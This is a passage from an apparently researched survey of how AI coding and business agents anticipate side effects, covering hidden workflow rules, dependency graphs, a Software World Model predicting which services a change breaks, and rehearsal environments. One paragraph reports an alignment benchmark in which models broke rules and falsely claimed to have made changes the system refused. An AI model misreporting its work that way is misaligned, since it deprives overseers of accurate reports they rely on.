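| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |

World of Workflows also separately scored predictions of the changes that rules made in other tables, counting a prediction as correct if it named the right table and column. Without the rules in the prompt, Opus 4.6 scored 4% and the other three models scored zero. With them, all four scored between 64% and 69%, so much of the apparent failure to understand the system was due to missing information.

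Models have trouble following long chains of effects even when they are given the rules. In one CascadeBench case, marking an invoice as fully matched set off six rules that made 44 changes. A model with all six rules in its prompt predicted 22 changes, of which 15 were right. It caught 75% of the changes made by the first two rules but only 11% of those made by later ones, and it missed a new payment record entirely. Models also tended to assume that a rule would change one record when it went through a whole list. Gupta and colleagues are right that models have this trouble, but their experiment couldn't separate it from not knowing the rules.

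The failures on the long tasks with logs are better evidence of a weakness in the models, because the agents had seen the effects of their earlier actions. They lost track of which users and incidents had changed, and treated a task as complete after a workflow had reversed it. They generally didn't try to undo violations. Log entries that didn't identify the record could still explain part of this.

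Even without logs, an agent could have avoided some violations. In the equipment example, it could not have known that assigning D would lower the user's clearance, but the new level was in the database afterwards. If the tool for looking up users returned that level, the agent could have discovered the change with one lookup before assigning E.

### Newer models

The original experiment used models from late 2025 or earlier. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues repeated its prediction test with two models from February 2026, again without giving them the rules. For a single action, Opus 4.6 scored 39.5% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 32.3%, compared with 35.8% for the older Sonnet 4.5 in the same test. Letting the two newer models query the live system raised both scores to about 44%. For five actions in a row, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 10.5% to 19.9%.

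Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 50 long tasks on later models. The closest evidence is from AutomationBench, a different test of business tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5 averaged 0.66 guardrail violations per task and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.55. Those models still broke constraints often, but the figures don't show whether hidden workflows were the reason. The newest models may do better on the long tasks, since the ones that Zhao and colleagues tested always followed up on any sign that a second record existed.

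### Learning the rules by experiment

Gupta and colleagues recommend that agents learn how a system responds, partly by making trial changes. Training on past changes has had limited success. After Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-4-31B on records from simulated companies, it scored 91.6% on similar cases. On CascadeBench, it scored 41.3%, not much better than the 38.0% it had scored before training, although it had the rules in both tests. (Trained predictors of software breakage are a separate line of research.)

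Letting an agent make trial changes has worked better, at least in a small system. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) set up nine ServiceNow tables with 25 rules. An agent edited records, watched what else changed, read the rule definitions and wrote down the rules it worked out. Three models averaged 82% when predicting the effects of new actions from these notes alone, and 74% with the lookup method, which read the rules afresh for each question.

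These scores come from a system with 25 rules, not thousands, in which the agent could read every definition. The agent also made between 91 and 480 trial reads and edits, depending on the model. In a company's live system, each trial edit could lower someone's clearance or send an approval request, so the agent would need a copy of the system to learn this way.

The notes also went out of date. Without telling the agent, the researchers changed one rule, later added another, and finally switched off the rule that recalculated an item's total when its quantity or price changed. All three models noticed the first two changes but missed the third. Each model edited the quantity and price fields, saw the total stay empty, and read a list of active rules that no longer included the recalculation rule, but still kept that rule in its notes.

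### Change logs outside the experiment

The agent sees a change log only after it has acted. In the equipment example, the log would show the drop in someone's clearance early enough for the agent to hold off on assigning E, and the agent could remember the pattern for next time, but the log couldn't prevent the first drop. YoloFS held file changes back until the user approved them, whereas the changes in ServiceNow have already happened by the time the agent reads about them. Undoing the original action may not be enough to reverse them. As the paper describes it, the clearance workflow only ever lowers a clearance, so taking D back would not restore the person's clearance to level 3.

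Real logs are also less complete than the ones in the experiment. Gupta and colleagues point out that they can be costly and slow, and that reading them often requires special access. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Auditing* (2025), the system tracks incidents, changes, problems and some other tables by default, and tracking busy system tables can hurt performance. Even in a tracked table, some updates go unrecorded, including those from bulk imports. One record described in *Exploring Auditing* has 132 updates in its history, but the log contains only seven of them. Some business rules also run in the background after the original change, so an agent that reads the log immediately may see only the early effects.

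People supervising agents can use the same logs. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models in simulated business systems. In 290 runs, a model broke a rule and made a false claim, most often that it had made a change the system had refused. The paper recommends recording every tool result outside the model and checking the system itself after an agent reports a change.

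For the online shop, a log of database changes has a more basic limit. The invoice script changes nothing in the orders database when it fails, so the log has no entry for the failure. The only sign in the database is that the script's usual query no longer succeeds. The models that Mishra and colleagues tested missed this kind of evidence when the recalculated total stopped appearing.

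## Giving agents a dependency graph: TDAD and the Repository Intelligence Graph

A dependency graph could show an agent what an action might affect before it acts, whereas a log of database changes shows the effects only afterwards. Researchers have tested this idea by giving coding agents graphs of the project they are working on.

### Where the edges come from

Programs can build a dependency graph from several kinds of record, and each kind leaves out different edges.

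| Record | Edges a program can find in it | Edges it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Imports, function calls and class inheritance | Names that the code puts together while running, such as `rates_de.csv`; anything in another repository |
| Build and test files | Which parts of a project need each other, which packages they use and which tests cover them | Connections that programs make while running, such as the invoice script's query; steps inside custom build scripts |
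| Recorded traffic between services | Which services contacted each other during the recording | Jobs that didn't run in that time, such as the monthly courier job |
| Cloud inventory | Which servers, networks and databases exist, and which connections the settings allow | Which programs use those connections, and for what |

Dependency graphs are usually built from source code. A parser turns each file into a tree of statements, and a second step matches each call or import to the function or file it refers to. This is fairly quick. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 133 seconds for a copy of the web framework Django with 367,000 lines of code. The program used in the paper records only links it can verify, so it leaves out calls whose target isn't determined until the software runs.

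Combining records fills some gaps, but some links exist only as matching text. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026) gives the example of a dashboard or alert connected to a service only by the name of a measurement. If someone renames the measurement, the alert may stop firing.

### Reachability in the online shop

*Reachability* is the forecast that a change will affect everything connected to the changed item by a path in the graph. Let an arrow from *m* to *d* mean that *m* needs *d*. For a set of changed components *D*, *Assay* (2026) defines the affected set as

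R(D) = D ∪ { *m* : *m* →* *d* for some *d* in D },

where →* means a chain of one or more arrows. In practice, a program starts at the changed component and follows the arrows backwards until it finds nothing new.

Leaving out the data warehouse, a complete graph of the programs that use the shop's orders table would look like this:

```
orders service            -> orders table
invoice script            -> orders table
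courier job               -> orders table
dashboard                 -> orders table, orders service
order_summary view        -> orders table
accountant's spreadsheet  -> order_summary view
```

Suppose the agent is about to rename the column `total`. A reachability search backwards from the orders table first finds the orders service, the invoice script, the courier job, the dashboard and the view, and then the accountant's spreadsheet. The agent gets six warnings, but only the invoice script and the dashboard break. The agent has already updated the orders service, the courier job reads other columns, and PostgreSQL keeps the view working. A graph with a separate node for each column would remove the warning about the courier job, but it would still give false alarms for the orders service, the view and the spreadsheet.

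The agent can't build this graph from the orders repository, though. That repository contains only the first line, so a reachability search would find the orders service and miss both programs that break.

A graph can at least record which dependencies are uncertain. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a method in which an edge can be marked "unknown". Following only the confirmed edges gives the components that are definitely affected by a change, and following the unknown edges as well adds those that might be. A program that parsed the courier job would find that it opens a file whose name starts with `rates_`, and could add an unknown edge from the job to every such file. The graph would then show that deleting `rates_de.csv` might affect the courier job. This works only if the program has access to the courier job's code.

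### TDAD and the map of tests

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) uses a graph to help agents avoid breaking passing tests. The tool parses a Python project and records its files, functions, classes and tests. It links tests to code mainly by name, so `test_foo.py` goes with `foo.py`. If several files match, it links the test to the one in the nearest folder.

When a file changes, TDAD scores each test that might be at risk. The score is 0.7 times a weight for the kind of link plus 0.3 times a confidence value:

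| Link between the test and the change | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test directly covers the changed code | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| The test depends on the changed file as a whole | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| The test reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

The agent gets a plain text file rather than the graph itself. Each line pairs a source file with a test file. The agent also gets 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the text file for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

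The main experiment used 100 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real Python projects. The model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, small enough to run on consumer hardware. It was tested in three setups, with default instructions, with instructions to write tests before code, and with both the test-first approach and the map. The last row of the table leaves out five bug reports that Alonso and colleagues list as having severe breakage.

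| | Default | Test-first | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Bugs for which the agent submitted a change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests that broke | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| The same rate without the five severe cases | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The main result is a 70% drop in the rate of broken tests. Test-first instructions without the map did worse than no extra instructions. Alonso and colleagues suggest that long instructions crowded useful code out of the small model's context and led it to attempt bigger changes.

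Both results depend almost entirely on the five severe cases. In one, the default agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the map broke 12, but the test-first agent without the map broke four. In the other four cases, the agent with the map submitted nothing, so it could not break anything. The researchers interpret its missing submissions as caution prompted by the map, but the test-first agent submitted almost as few changes without the map.

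Leaving out the worst cases slightly understates the map's value, since avoiding a disaster matters a lot. But about a third of the changes submitted with the map broke at least one test, compared with 30% of those submitted without it, so the experiment is weak evidence that the map made ordinary changes safer.

A second trial used 25 bug reports and a different small model. The model fixed eight bugs with the map and six without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No tests broke in either case.

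Even a perfect map of tests wouldn't have saved the shop's invoices, because the orders service's tests all passed.

### The Repository Intelligence Graph

*Repository Intelligence Graph* (Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai, 2026) describes a graph of larger units. Its nodes are the parts of a project that developers build separately, along with the tests and outside packages. For projects that use the build tool CMake, a program extracts the graph from CMake's records and marks anything it can't determine as unknown. The researchers wrote the graphs for other build tools by hand. The agent receives the whole graph at the start as structured text, which averages about 5,000 tokens, and is instructed to treat it as authoritative.

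The researchers tested the Repository Intelligence Graph on eight repositories. One was MetaFFI, a real project that connects programs written in different languages. They created the other seven with help from a language model; these included a small "hello world" program, a set of services and a compiler. Three agents each answered 30 questions per repository, with and without the graph. Some questions needed only a lookup, such as whether one component depends on another. Others required following chains of dependencies, such as which components a failed build would affect.

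| Agent | Correct without the graph | Correct with it | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 89.2% | 98.8% | 54.9% |
| Codex (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 89.2% | 97.1% | 66.2% |
| Cursor (Composer-1) | 82.1% | 93.8% | 48.3% |

On average across the repositories, accuracy rose 12.2% in relative terms and the time taken fell 53.9%. The largest gain was on a web project in four languages, where accuracy rose from 67.8% to 84.4% and the average time fell from 440 seconds to 114.

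The time savings are convincing, because an agent with the graph doesn't have to work out the project's structure from its build files. The accuracy figures probably overstate how much the graph helps, since the researchers wrote questions that its contents could answer. The agents also didn't change anything, so the study shows that a graph helps them describe dependencies, but not that it keeps them from breaking any.

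### The four questions Cursor got wrong

Cursor answered four of its 240 questions correctly without the graph but incorrectly with it. This did not happen with either of the other two agents. All four questions required a list of every component that a change or failure would affect, and the graph contained the answer to each.

The researchers asked Cursor which services and bundles in the web project would be affected if a core package failed to build. Without the graph, Cursor ran the project's package commands and read many of its package lists, which was slow but led to the right answer. With the graph, it found the core package but followed only the nearest links, so its answer left out components further along the chain. When the researchers asked again and told it to compute the full chain of dependencies, it did so correctly. On MetaFFI, it also named only some direct dependents.

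The format may have contributed, because a component's `depends_on_ids` field lists what that component needs. To find what depends on the component, an agent has to search the other entries for its ID, then repeat the search for each dependent it finds.

The researchers couldn't see the model's reasoning, so they based their explanation on replayed questions and records of what Cursor did. Answers also vary from run to run. The graph helped Cursor far more than it hurt, since the totals imply that Cursor got about 32 questions right only with the graph.

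### Why callers are harder to find

*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says it is "far easier" for a language model to recognise the functions that a given function calls than to trace its callers. Suppose the orders service has a function called `save_order`. Its code contains the name of every function it calls directly, and the import lines at the top of the file usually show where those functions come from. But a function that calls `save_order` could be in any file.

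Liu and colleagues checked 60 steps by hand and found that their model had identified all the called functions in 93.22% of cases. They didn't run the same check on callers. To compare language models with ordinary program analysis, they cite *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models* (2024), which tested models on mapping the calls in small Python programs. PyCG, an ordinary analysis program, got 569 of 599 cases exactly right in under a second, while the best language model got 518 and took almost nine minutes. Those models are old, but there is still little reason to have a model work out calls that an ordinary program can list quickly.

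When a change to a function breaks other code, it usually breaks the function's callers. If an agent changes `save_order`, the functions that `save_order` calls will usually keep working, but a caller that relied on the old behaviour may fail. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) examined 1,455 language-model rewrites meant to tidy code without changing what it does. It detected at least one broken caller in 106 of the rewrites, and more than 20 broken callers in 17 of them.

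An agent can be fairly sure it has found everything a function calls after reading the whole function, but to be sure it has found every caller, it has to know all the places where callers might be. For the shop's orders table, those places include the finance team's repository and an old server.

### Graphs that agents don't consult

Agents that have a tool for finding a function's callers seldom use it to find them. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents CodeGraph, a popular tool that can list callers and estimate what a change would affect. The instructions made it the main way to find functions and trace calls.

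The agents used CodeGraph in 74% to 97.5% of tasks, depending on the setting, but mostly to read source code. Requests for callers made up 0.56% to 6.29% of their queries, and requests for the impact of a change made up at most 2.58%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 made no impact queries, and on one set of 200 tasks it requested callers about once per 80 tasks. CodeGraph left the share of solved tasks largely unchanged and raised costs by up to 28%.

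These tasks were bug fixes graded with each project's own tests, so agents had little to gain from looking for distant callers. They might ask more often before renaming something that many programs share.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues also found in a 20-task trial that agents mostly ignored an optional call-graph tool and searched the text instead. They responded by writing the graph into the code as comments, for example:

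```
# function _get_locale_dirs
# used by: fetch, lang_stats, update_catalogs
```

An agent that opens this function sees its callers without a separate query. With comments listing both callers and called functions, Codex's top five guesses included every function that needed repair in 85.4% of tasks, up from 83.2%. On a harder set, the figure rose from 61.9% to 63.1%. Like the CodeGraph study, this one measured how well agents find bugs, not whether they avoid side effects. *LARGER* (2026) similarly adds information from a graph to the results of an agent's ordinary text searches.

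### What better tools can fix

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The edge is missing | A graph of the orders repository doesn't contain the invoice script | Include more repositories and other records, and mark uncertain edges |
| The agent doesn't consult the graph | Claude Code never asks CodeGraph about the impact of a change | Run the query automatically before each change |
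| The agent misreads the graph | Cursor stops after one or two steps | Compute the full reachable set in ordinary code and give the agent the finished list |

Better tools can largely fix agents' failures to consult or read a dependency graph. Following edges backwards takes a few lines of code, and the software around the agent can run that code even if the model does not request it.

Missing edges are harder to fix. Wider access would add the invoice script to the graph, but a program can't extract a link that doesn't appear in any of its records. A language model can sometimes still predict the breakage. Su and colleagues trained one on the results of trial changes, and it caught failures caused by links missing from the graph.

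Even with a complete list, an agent would still have to judge which items are real dependents. Four of the six warnings about the shop's rename were false alarms, and an agent that sees many false alarms may start to dismiss warnings. katIA, the system in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026), first computes the list with a program, then uses language models to assess each item and give evidence for the verdict. That could shorten the list, but a wrong verdict could remove a real dependent.

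### Live maps of running systems

Some researchers have given agents maps of live services, but to diagnose failures that have already happened. *GALA* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents GALA+, which uses service dependencies to limit where the agent looks. Its first guess at the cause was right over 25 percentage points more often than that of the best competing system based on a language model. *PRAXIS* (2025) gets its map from a monitor that tracks services in real time. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) combines declared dependencies with Kubernetes' current record of what is running where.

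Good results in diagnosis may not carry over to predicting side effects. Diagnosis usually starts from a failed component and traces what it depends on. An agent planning a change has to find the components that depend on what it is changing, before any failure has shown it where to look.

*InfraBench* (2026) is closer to the problem because it tests agents on running infrastructure and considers whether neighbouring components survive. But no published study appears to have given agents a live service map or a cloud inventory and measured whether they then broke fewer dependents. The evidence on dependency graphs for agents that make changes is limited to single repositories.

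## Predicting what a change will break: the Software World Model experiment

Checking reachability in a dependency graph produced six warnings about the online shop's column rename, and four were false alarms. When the graph is incomplete, this method also misses dependents that break. In October 2026 Su and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error with a *Software World Model*, a language model they trained on the recorded results of changes to test systems. The model predicts the blast set from a proposed change and the part of the dependency graph around it.

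### Explore, learn and act

Ordinary records of agents at work are poor training data for predicting what a change will break, because they contain only one action from each situation. If a rename on Monday breaks two programs and a deletion on Tuesday breaks none, the difference might be due to the actions or to something else that changed overnight. In the *explore* stage, the researchers therefore used systems they could reset. From one saved state, they tried several changes, such as a sensible one, a plausible alternative, a risky one and a subtly wrong one. After each change, they recorded what broke and restored the state.

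Trials take time, so it helps to focus them on components where earlier results contradicted the graph. The researchers compared this targeting with random selection on real software libraries, trying 450 changes with each method. Among changes that passed the library's own tests, 24.4% of the targeted ones broke something the graph had missed, compared with 15.7% of the random ones.

The *learn* stage trains a language model on these records. The model reads a text description of the change, up to 30 edges from the surrounding graph, and the results of any earlier checks. It then predicts which services will break, what kind of dependency is responsible, and whether the changed repository's tests would detect the breakage. The model first trains on worked examples. It then makes its own predictions, and a program rewards it according to how well each predicted blast set matches the real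 one.

In the *act* stage, an agent uses the predictions before a change goes live. It can choose the least harmful of several changes, update a dependent in advance, or run a check. Su and colleagues tested this both with fixed rules that turned a separate model's predictions into decisions and with the trained model itself as the agent.

### Why some error always remains

Suppose two shops have the same recorded graph, and in both the dashboard gets its "latest sales" from the orders service. The agent installs the same upgrade in each, and the orders start arriving in no particular sequence. One dashboard still works because it sorts the orders itself, but the other shows the wrong list because it relies on the sequence in which they arrive. A predictor that uses only the graph and the change has to make the same forecast for both shops.

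Take all the systems with the same graph *G* that face the same change *a*, and let *p* be the share in which a certain dependent breaks. If the predictor gives that dependent a break probability of *f*, its average squared error is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Training can bring *f* closer to *p*, which shrinks the last term, but it can't change *p*(1 − *p*). If the dashboard breaks in half of these shops, the best forecast is 50%, with an average error of 0.25. Reachability treats every connected component as certain to break, so its error is 0.5.

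Su and colleagues state the limit for all components together:

E[ ‖**1**_B − *f*(*G*, *a*)‖² ] ≥ E[ Var(*B* | *G*, *a*) ]

Here **1**_B is a list with a 1 for each component that breaks and a 0 for each that doesn't, and Var is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the components. E is the average over systems and changes.

The right-hand side is above zero partly because some dependents tolerate a change that breaks others, as with the two dashboards, and partly because graphs omit links. In the synthetic systems, 34.8% of broken dependents could be reached only through a link the researchers had removed from the graph. That share follows from the removal rates they chose, so it isn't an estimate for real companies.

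To get below this limit, a predictor needs other information, such as the dependent's code or the result of running it. The Software World Model uses the results of earlier checks, but it has the same limit as any other predictor when those results contain no information about the dependent.

### How well the model predicted blast sets

Each synthetic system had four to seven services, a shared library, and usually some databases. A simulator determined what broke by applying rules to the complete graph. For example, renaming a database column broke the other services that read it, and breakage had a 40% chance of spreading one step further. The model therefore had to learn a fairly small set of rules, which real software doesn't follow as consistently.

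The main measure, *blast-set F1*, compares the predicted blast set with the real one:

F1 = 2 × (correct predictions) / (components predicted + components that broke)

A perfect prediction scores 1. For the shop's rename, reachability on a complete graph predicts six breakages, two of which happen, so it scores 2 × 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A model that predicted only the invoice script's breakage would miss the dashboard but score higher, at 0.67, because it raised no false alarms. On a graph of the orders repository alone, reachability predicts only that the orders service will break, which it doesn't, so it scores 0.

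| Test | Reachability | Software World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic systems, all forecasts | 0.431 | 0.571 |
| Synthetic systems, breakage involving omitted links | 0.189 | 0.304 |
| Real libraries, breakage involving omitted links | 0.137 | 0.198 |

The score of 0.571 is the average of three training runs, which scored between 0.537 and 0.611 on the same 90 forecasts. In the real-library test, the researchers changed a library and ran the test suites of packages that depend on it, so the failures were real. The graph missed breakage in 137 of the 984 records. The model's gain there was small, and scores varied by about 0.04 between training runs. The researchers put less weight on overall F1 for the real libraries because always predicting no breakage also scored fairly well.

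Nearly all of the model's gain on real libraries came from a description of how each dependent used the changed function. Without that description, the model scored 0.142, about the same as reachability. The shop's agent couldn't supply one for the invoice script because it can't read the finance team's code.

The synthetic test was also easier than the shop's problem because whenever the researchers removed a link, they left a weaker clue in the graph, such as a general dependency between two repositories or a configuration entry containing another service's address. The model could learn which clues tend to indicate a real link. The shop's orders repository contained no such clue about the invoice script.

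Even with these clues, omitted links remained the main problem. Across nine versions of the model, 85% of the breakages it missed and 96% of its false alarms were in components that reachability couldn't find. The false alarms suggest that its predictions were often guesses about links the graph didn't contain.

### Training the agent itself

For the agent tests, Su and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which is very small by current standards. The agent received a predetermined change, listed the dependents that might break, and chose which to adapt in advance. The synthetic test had 40 tasks from seven systems that the model hadn't seen in training, and the real-library test also used unfamiliar libraries.

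| | Synthetic, untrained | Synthetic, trained | Real libraries, untrained | Real libraries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected dependents that the agent listed | 44.4% | 58.6% | 27.6% | 49.9% |
| Services left broken per task | 0.600 | 0.363 | 0.387 | 0.309 |
| Return | 0.721 | 0.773 | 0.453 | 0.613 |

*Return* is a score that starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each service left broken, 0.05 for each dependent adapted, and 0.05 for releasing the change. Training reduced the number of broken services by about 40% on the synthetic systems and 20% on the real libraries.

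Return rose more on the real libraries, by 0.16, but fewer breakages explain only about 0.02 of that. If the published formula applies there too, the rest came from adapting fewer dependents, about five per task instead of eight. That would be a useful reduction in work, since many of those adaptations must have been unnecessary. But these counts are puzzling, because the two real-library systems that the paper describes have only four dependents each.

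Some of the improvement may come from training on software behaviour in general. The researchers also trained same-sized agents using their own versions of two earlier methods, which teach a model to predict what a program or tool will return. Those agents left 0.351 and 0.360 services broken per task on the real libraries, so they achieved part of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they would need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning to isolate the effect of learning about consequences.

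Choosing the training changes carefully helped mainly when there were few of them. With 100 records, targeted exploration gave a return of 0.765 on the synthetic tasks, compared with 0.745 for random exploration. With 360 records, random exploration was slightly ahead, at 0.772 against 0.765.

### When to adapt, check or leave a dependent

A probability is more useful than a yes or no because the agent has to decide how much effort to spend on each dependent. The researchers got probabilities by sampling up to 64 predictions from the model for the same change. If the dashboard appears in 16 of 64 predicted blast sets, its break probability is 25%.

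In the paper's example costs, adapting a dependent costs 0.05, leaving it to break costs 0.25, and checking it costs 0.01. A check reveals whether the dependent would break, so the agent adapts it only if necessary. For a break probability β, the expected costs are:

- leave it alone: 0.25β
- adapt it: 0.05
- check it first: 0.01 + 0.05β

| Break probability | Leave | Adapt | Check first | Cheapest choice |
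|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0075 | 0.0500 | 0.0115 | Leave |
| 10% | 0.0250 | 0.0500 | 0.0150 | Check |
| 60% | 0.1500 | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | Check |
| 90% | 0.2250 | 0.0500 | 0.0550 | Adapt |

Leaving the dependent alone has the lowest expected penalty when its break probability is below 5%, checking does from 5% to 80%, and adapting does above 80%. If the penalty for a check is 0.02, checking is the best option only between 10% and 60%. At 0.04, checking is never better than the other two options, and the agent should adapt anything with a break probability above 20%. Reachability assigns only 0% or 100%, so an agent that trusted it would never check anything.

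After each check, the agent updates the other probabilities by giving more weight to the predictions that agree with the result. For example, if the invoice script turns out to break, predictions that included this failure count for more, and so do the other failures they included.

The right thresholds depend heavily on the cost of a failure. If a missed night of invoices costs the shop 100 times as much as adapting the script, checking is worthwhile at any break probability above about 0.2%. A model that makes 64 predictions can't estimate a risk that small, because even one appearance in 64 is 1.6%. An agent that knows the script exists should therefore check it even if the model never lists it.

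### Where simpler methods did better

Reachability was better at predicting failures that spread along recorded links. On the real libraries, it scored 0.675 for those failures, while the version of the model that did best on omitted links scored 0.575. A larger model scored 0.689 in a single run. Su and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. An agent could use the graph for the links it contains and the model to look for others.

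In one comparison on the synthetic systems, logistic regression had the highest overall F1. This simple statistical model estimated a probability from the type of change, the number and kinds of links, and the distance between components. Supervised risk models also made better decisions about which dependents to adapt, with a return of 0.794, or 0.764 with added noise, compared with 0.757 for the Software World Model and 0.685 for reachability. When a simulator applies a few fixed rules, a language model may add little to a good table of features.

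Checking every dependent did better still with a penalty of 0.01 per check, for a return of 0.826. With a penalty of 0.02, the return was 0.780, above the Software World Model's 0.757 but below the supervised models' 0.794. The returns for checking already subtract these penalties. At about 4.6 checks per task, checking everything would fall behind the supervised models once the penalty per check exceeded about 0.017, and behind the Software World Model at about 0.025.

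Combining predictions with checks helped less than the decision rule might suggest. At 0.01 per check, the model's plans returned 0.764 when it checked only the dependents it was unsure about. Adjusting its probabilities to match results from the training systems raised this to 0.775. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, because the model never checks a dependent that it wrongly predicts to be safe.

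The researchers also tried a full trial run, which revealed the whole blast set at once. Running one before every change gave an overall score of 0.823. Using the model's predictions to decide when to run one gave the same score but cut spending on trials from 0.050 to 0.010 per task. Such a model might therefore be useful in a company where trial runs are slow or scarce.

A higher F1 also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because two predictors can make the same number of mistakes but one can make them where they matter less. The researchers took the correct answers and added errors until their F1 matched the model's. Compared with these altered answers, the model was better at choosing which dependents to adapt but worse at picking the least harmful of several changes.

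More information can also make predictions worse. When the researchers added details about the running system to the graph, the model's F1 fell, probably because the new details displaced other edges under the 30-edge limit. Doubling the limit raised F1 from 0.469 to 0.592.

### How far the results apply

The predictors that produced the main F1 scores had only half a billion parameters, and the agent comparison included no frontier model. A current model might find more of the affected dependents without special training, or gain more from the same training. A company's system may also have hundreds of services, so checking every dependent would take more work than it did in this experiment, and prediction would be more useful.

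Four of the paper's six authors list an affiliation with Causal Dynamics Lab, which has a commercial interest in the idea. A company announcement on the trade site DRJ names one of the four, Hasibul Haque, as the company's chief executive. Intellyx's *Causal Dynamics Lab* describes the company's product as simulating every code change before deployment. The paper does report results unfavourable to its method, including the success of simply checking everything.

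The experiment also assumes that the systems an agent will change resemble the training systems. The real-library test partly relaxed this assumption, but the models that Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues trained on past changes in business software lost most of their advantage on unfamiliar tables.

*Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) instead uses a model that predicts the result of an action in an unfamiliar database system without further training, based on a record of past actions and their results in that system. For the shop, that record would have to include the effects of earlier changes on the finance team's programs.

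A model learned from trial changes can also have gaps. In experiments by Mishra and colleagues, agents recovered 14 to 17 of the 20 business rules that their notes could express. They missed the others mainly because they never tried an action that would reveal them. The explore stage of a Software World Model carries the same risk.

### Other predictions about code changes

Many systems for predicting the effects of code changes cover only what the agent can already see. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent to forecast the result of its next test and to label each forecast as reliable or unreliable. Its forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during training. The agent solved 57.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for an agent trained the same way without forecasts. But for all four of the shop's changes, the correct forecast would have been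 that the tests would pass.

In *Neural Change Prediction*, Plein (2026) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 predicted with 95% accuracy how a single code change would alter a program's output. The task covered only the output of the changed program, so the model didn't have to work out which other programs use it.

Finding the affected code is hard even inside one project. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* tested katIA on identifying the other code that developers changed as a consequence of the main fix, using bug fixes from 22 Java projects. katIA's best F1 was 33.3%, or 29.1% when names had to match exactly. In earlier work by the same group, GPT-5 with a simple prompt had a median F1 of zero. These scores measure agreement with the developers' edits, so they aren't directly comparable to blast-set F1.

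Companies also use models that estimate the risk of a change as a whole. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of changes to live software at Prime Video led to incidents that required a formal review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score that can, for example, catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. If Meta had Prime Video's 5% incident rate, about 30% of the flagged changes would cause an incident, compared with about 2% of the rest.

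Meta uses the score to help decide which changes, including many written by agents, can go live without human review. Changes that its automated system reviewed had one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. Much of that difference is probably due to selection, since the system is meant for low-risk changes. An agent can use the score as a warning to slow down before renaming a column, but the score doesn't show that the invoice script is the reason for caution.

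An agent also has to use a prediction once it has one. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try actions in an exact copy of a game or simulated room before acting for real. Most did slightly worse on average with the copy available, although the GPT-5 models improved. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions, some models used simulation less than 1% of the time. Newer models may use simulation better, but software around the agent could also run the prediction automatically before every change, as it could with a dependency graph query.

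## Rehearsing a change in a copy of the system

An agent can make a change in a copy of the system and see what fails, instead of predicting what the change will break. Su and colleagues could copy their small simulated systems completely. Companies usually copy only part of a system, so a trial won't reveal failures in the programs they leave out.

### Four kinds of copy

A *staging environment* is a lasting copy of the system that many teams share. Each team installs new versions of its programs there before releasing them to users. An agent would install its change there, run tests against the whole system and read the logs. *Environment use cases*, a planning document from a US government software team, says that without a place to test certain changes, engineers had to "plan and pray".

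Sharing a copy causes conflicts. *Ephie*, a post by engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek, points out that each engineer wants to put possibly faulty code into staging but needs everything else there to work.

A *preview environment* avoids this by giving each change its own short-lived copy. Copying every service each time can be too expensive. Lyft's full copies for individual developers became impractical as the number of services grew, according to InfoQ (2022). SeatGeek therefore copies only some services. A program in the preview first looks for a service there and uses the one in staging if it finds none (Edmunds, 2025, *Testing Microservices Without Cloning the World*).

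A *database branch* is a separate version of a database that starts with the same structure and data. Many branches are copy-on-write, like Railway's backups, so even a branch of a large database is quick to make. The agent can run a migration on the branch, check the result and then delete the branch. Some systems, such as the one in *Zeta-Lite* (2026), can also merge the branch back into the original database, including schema changes.

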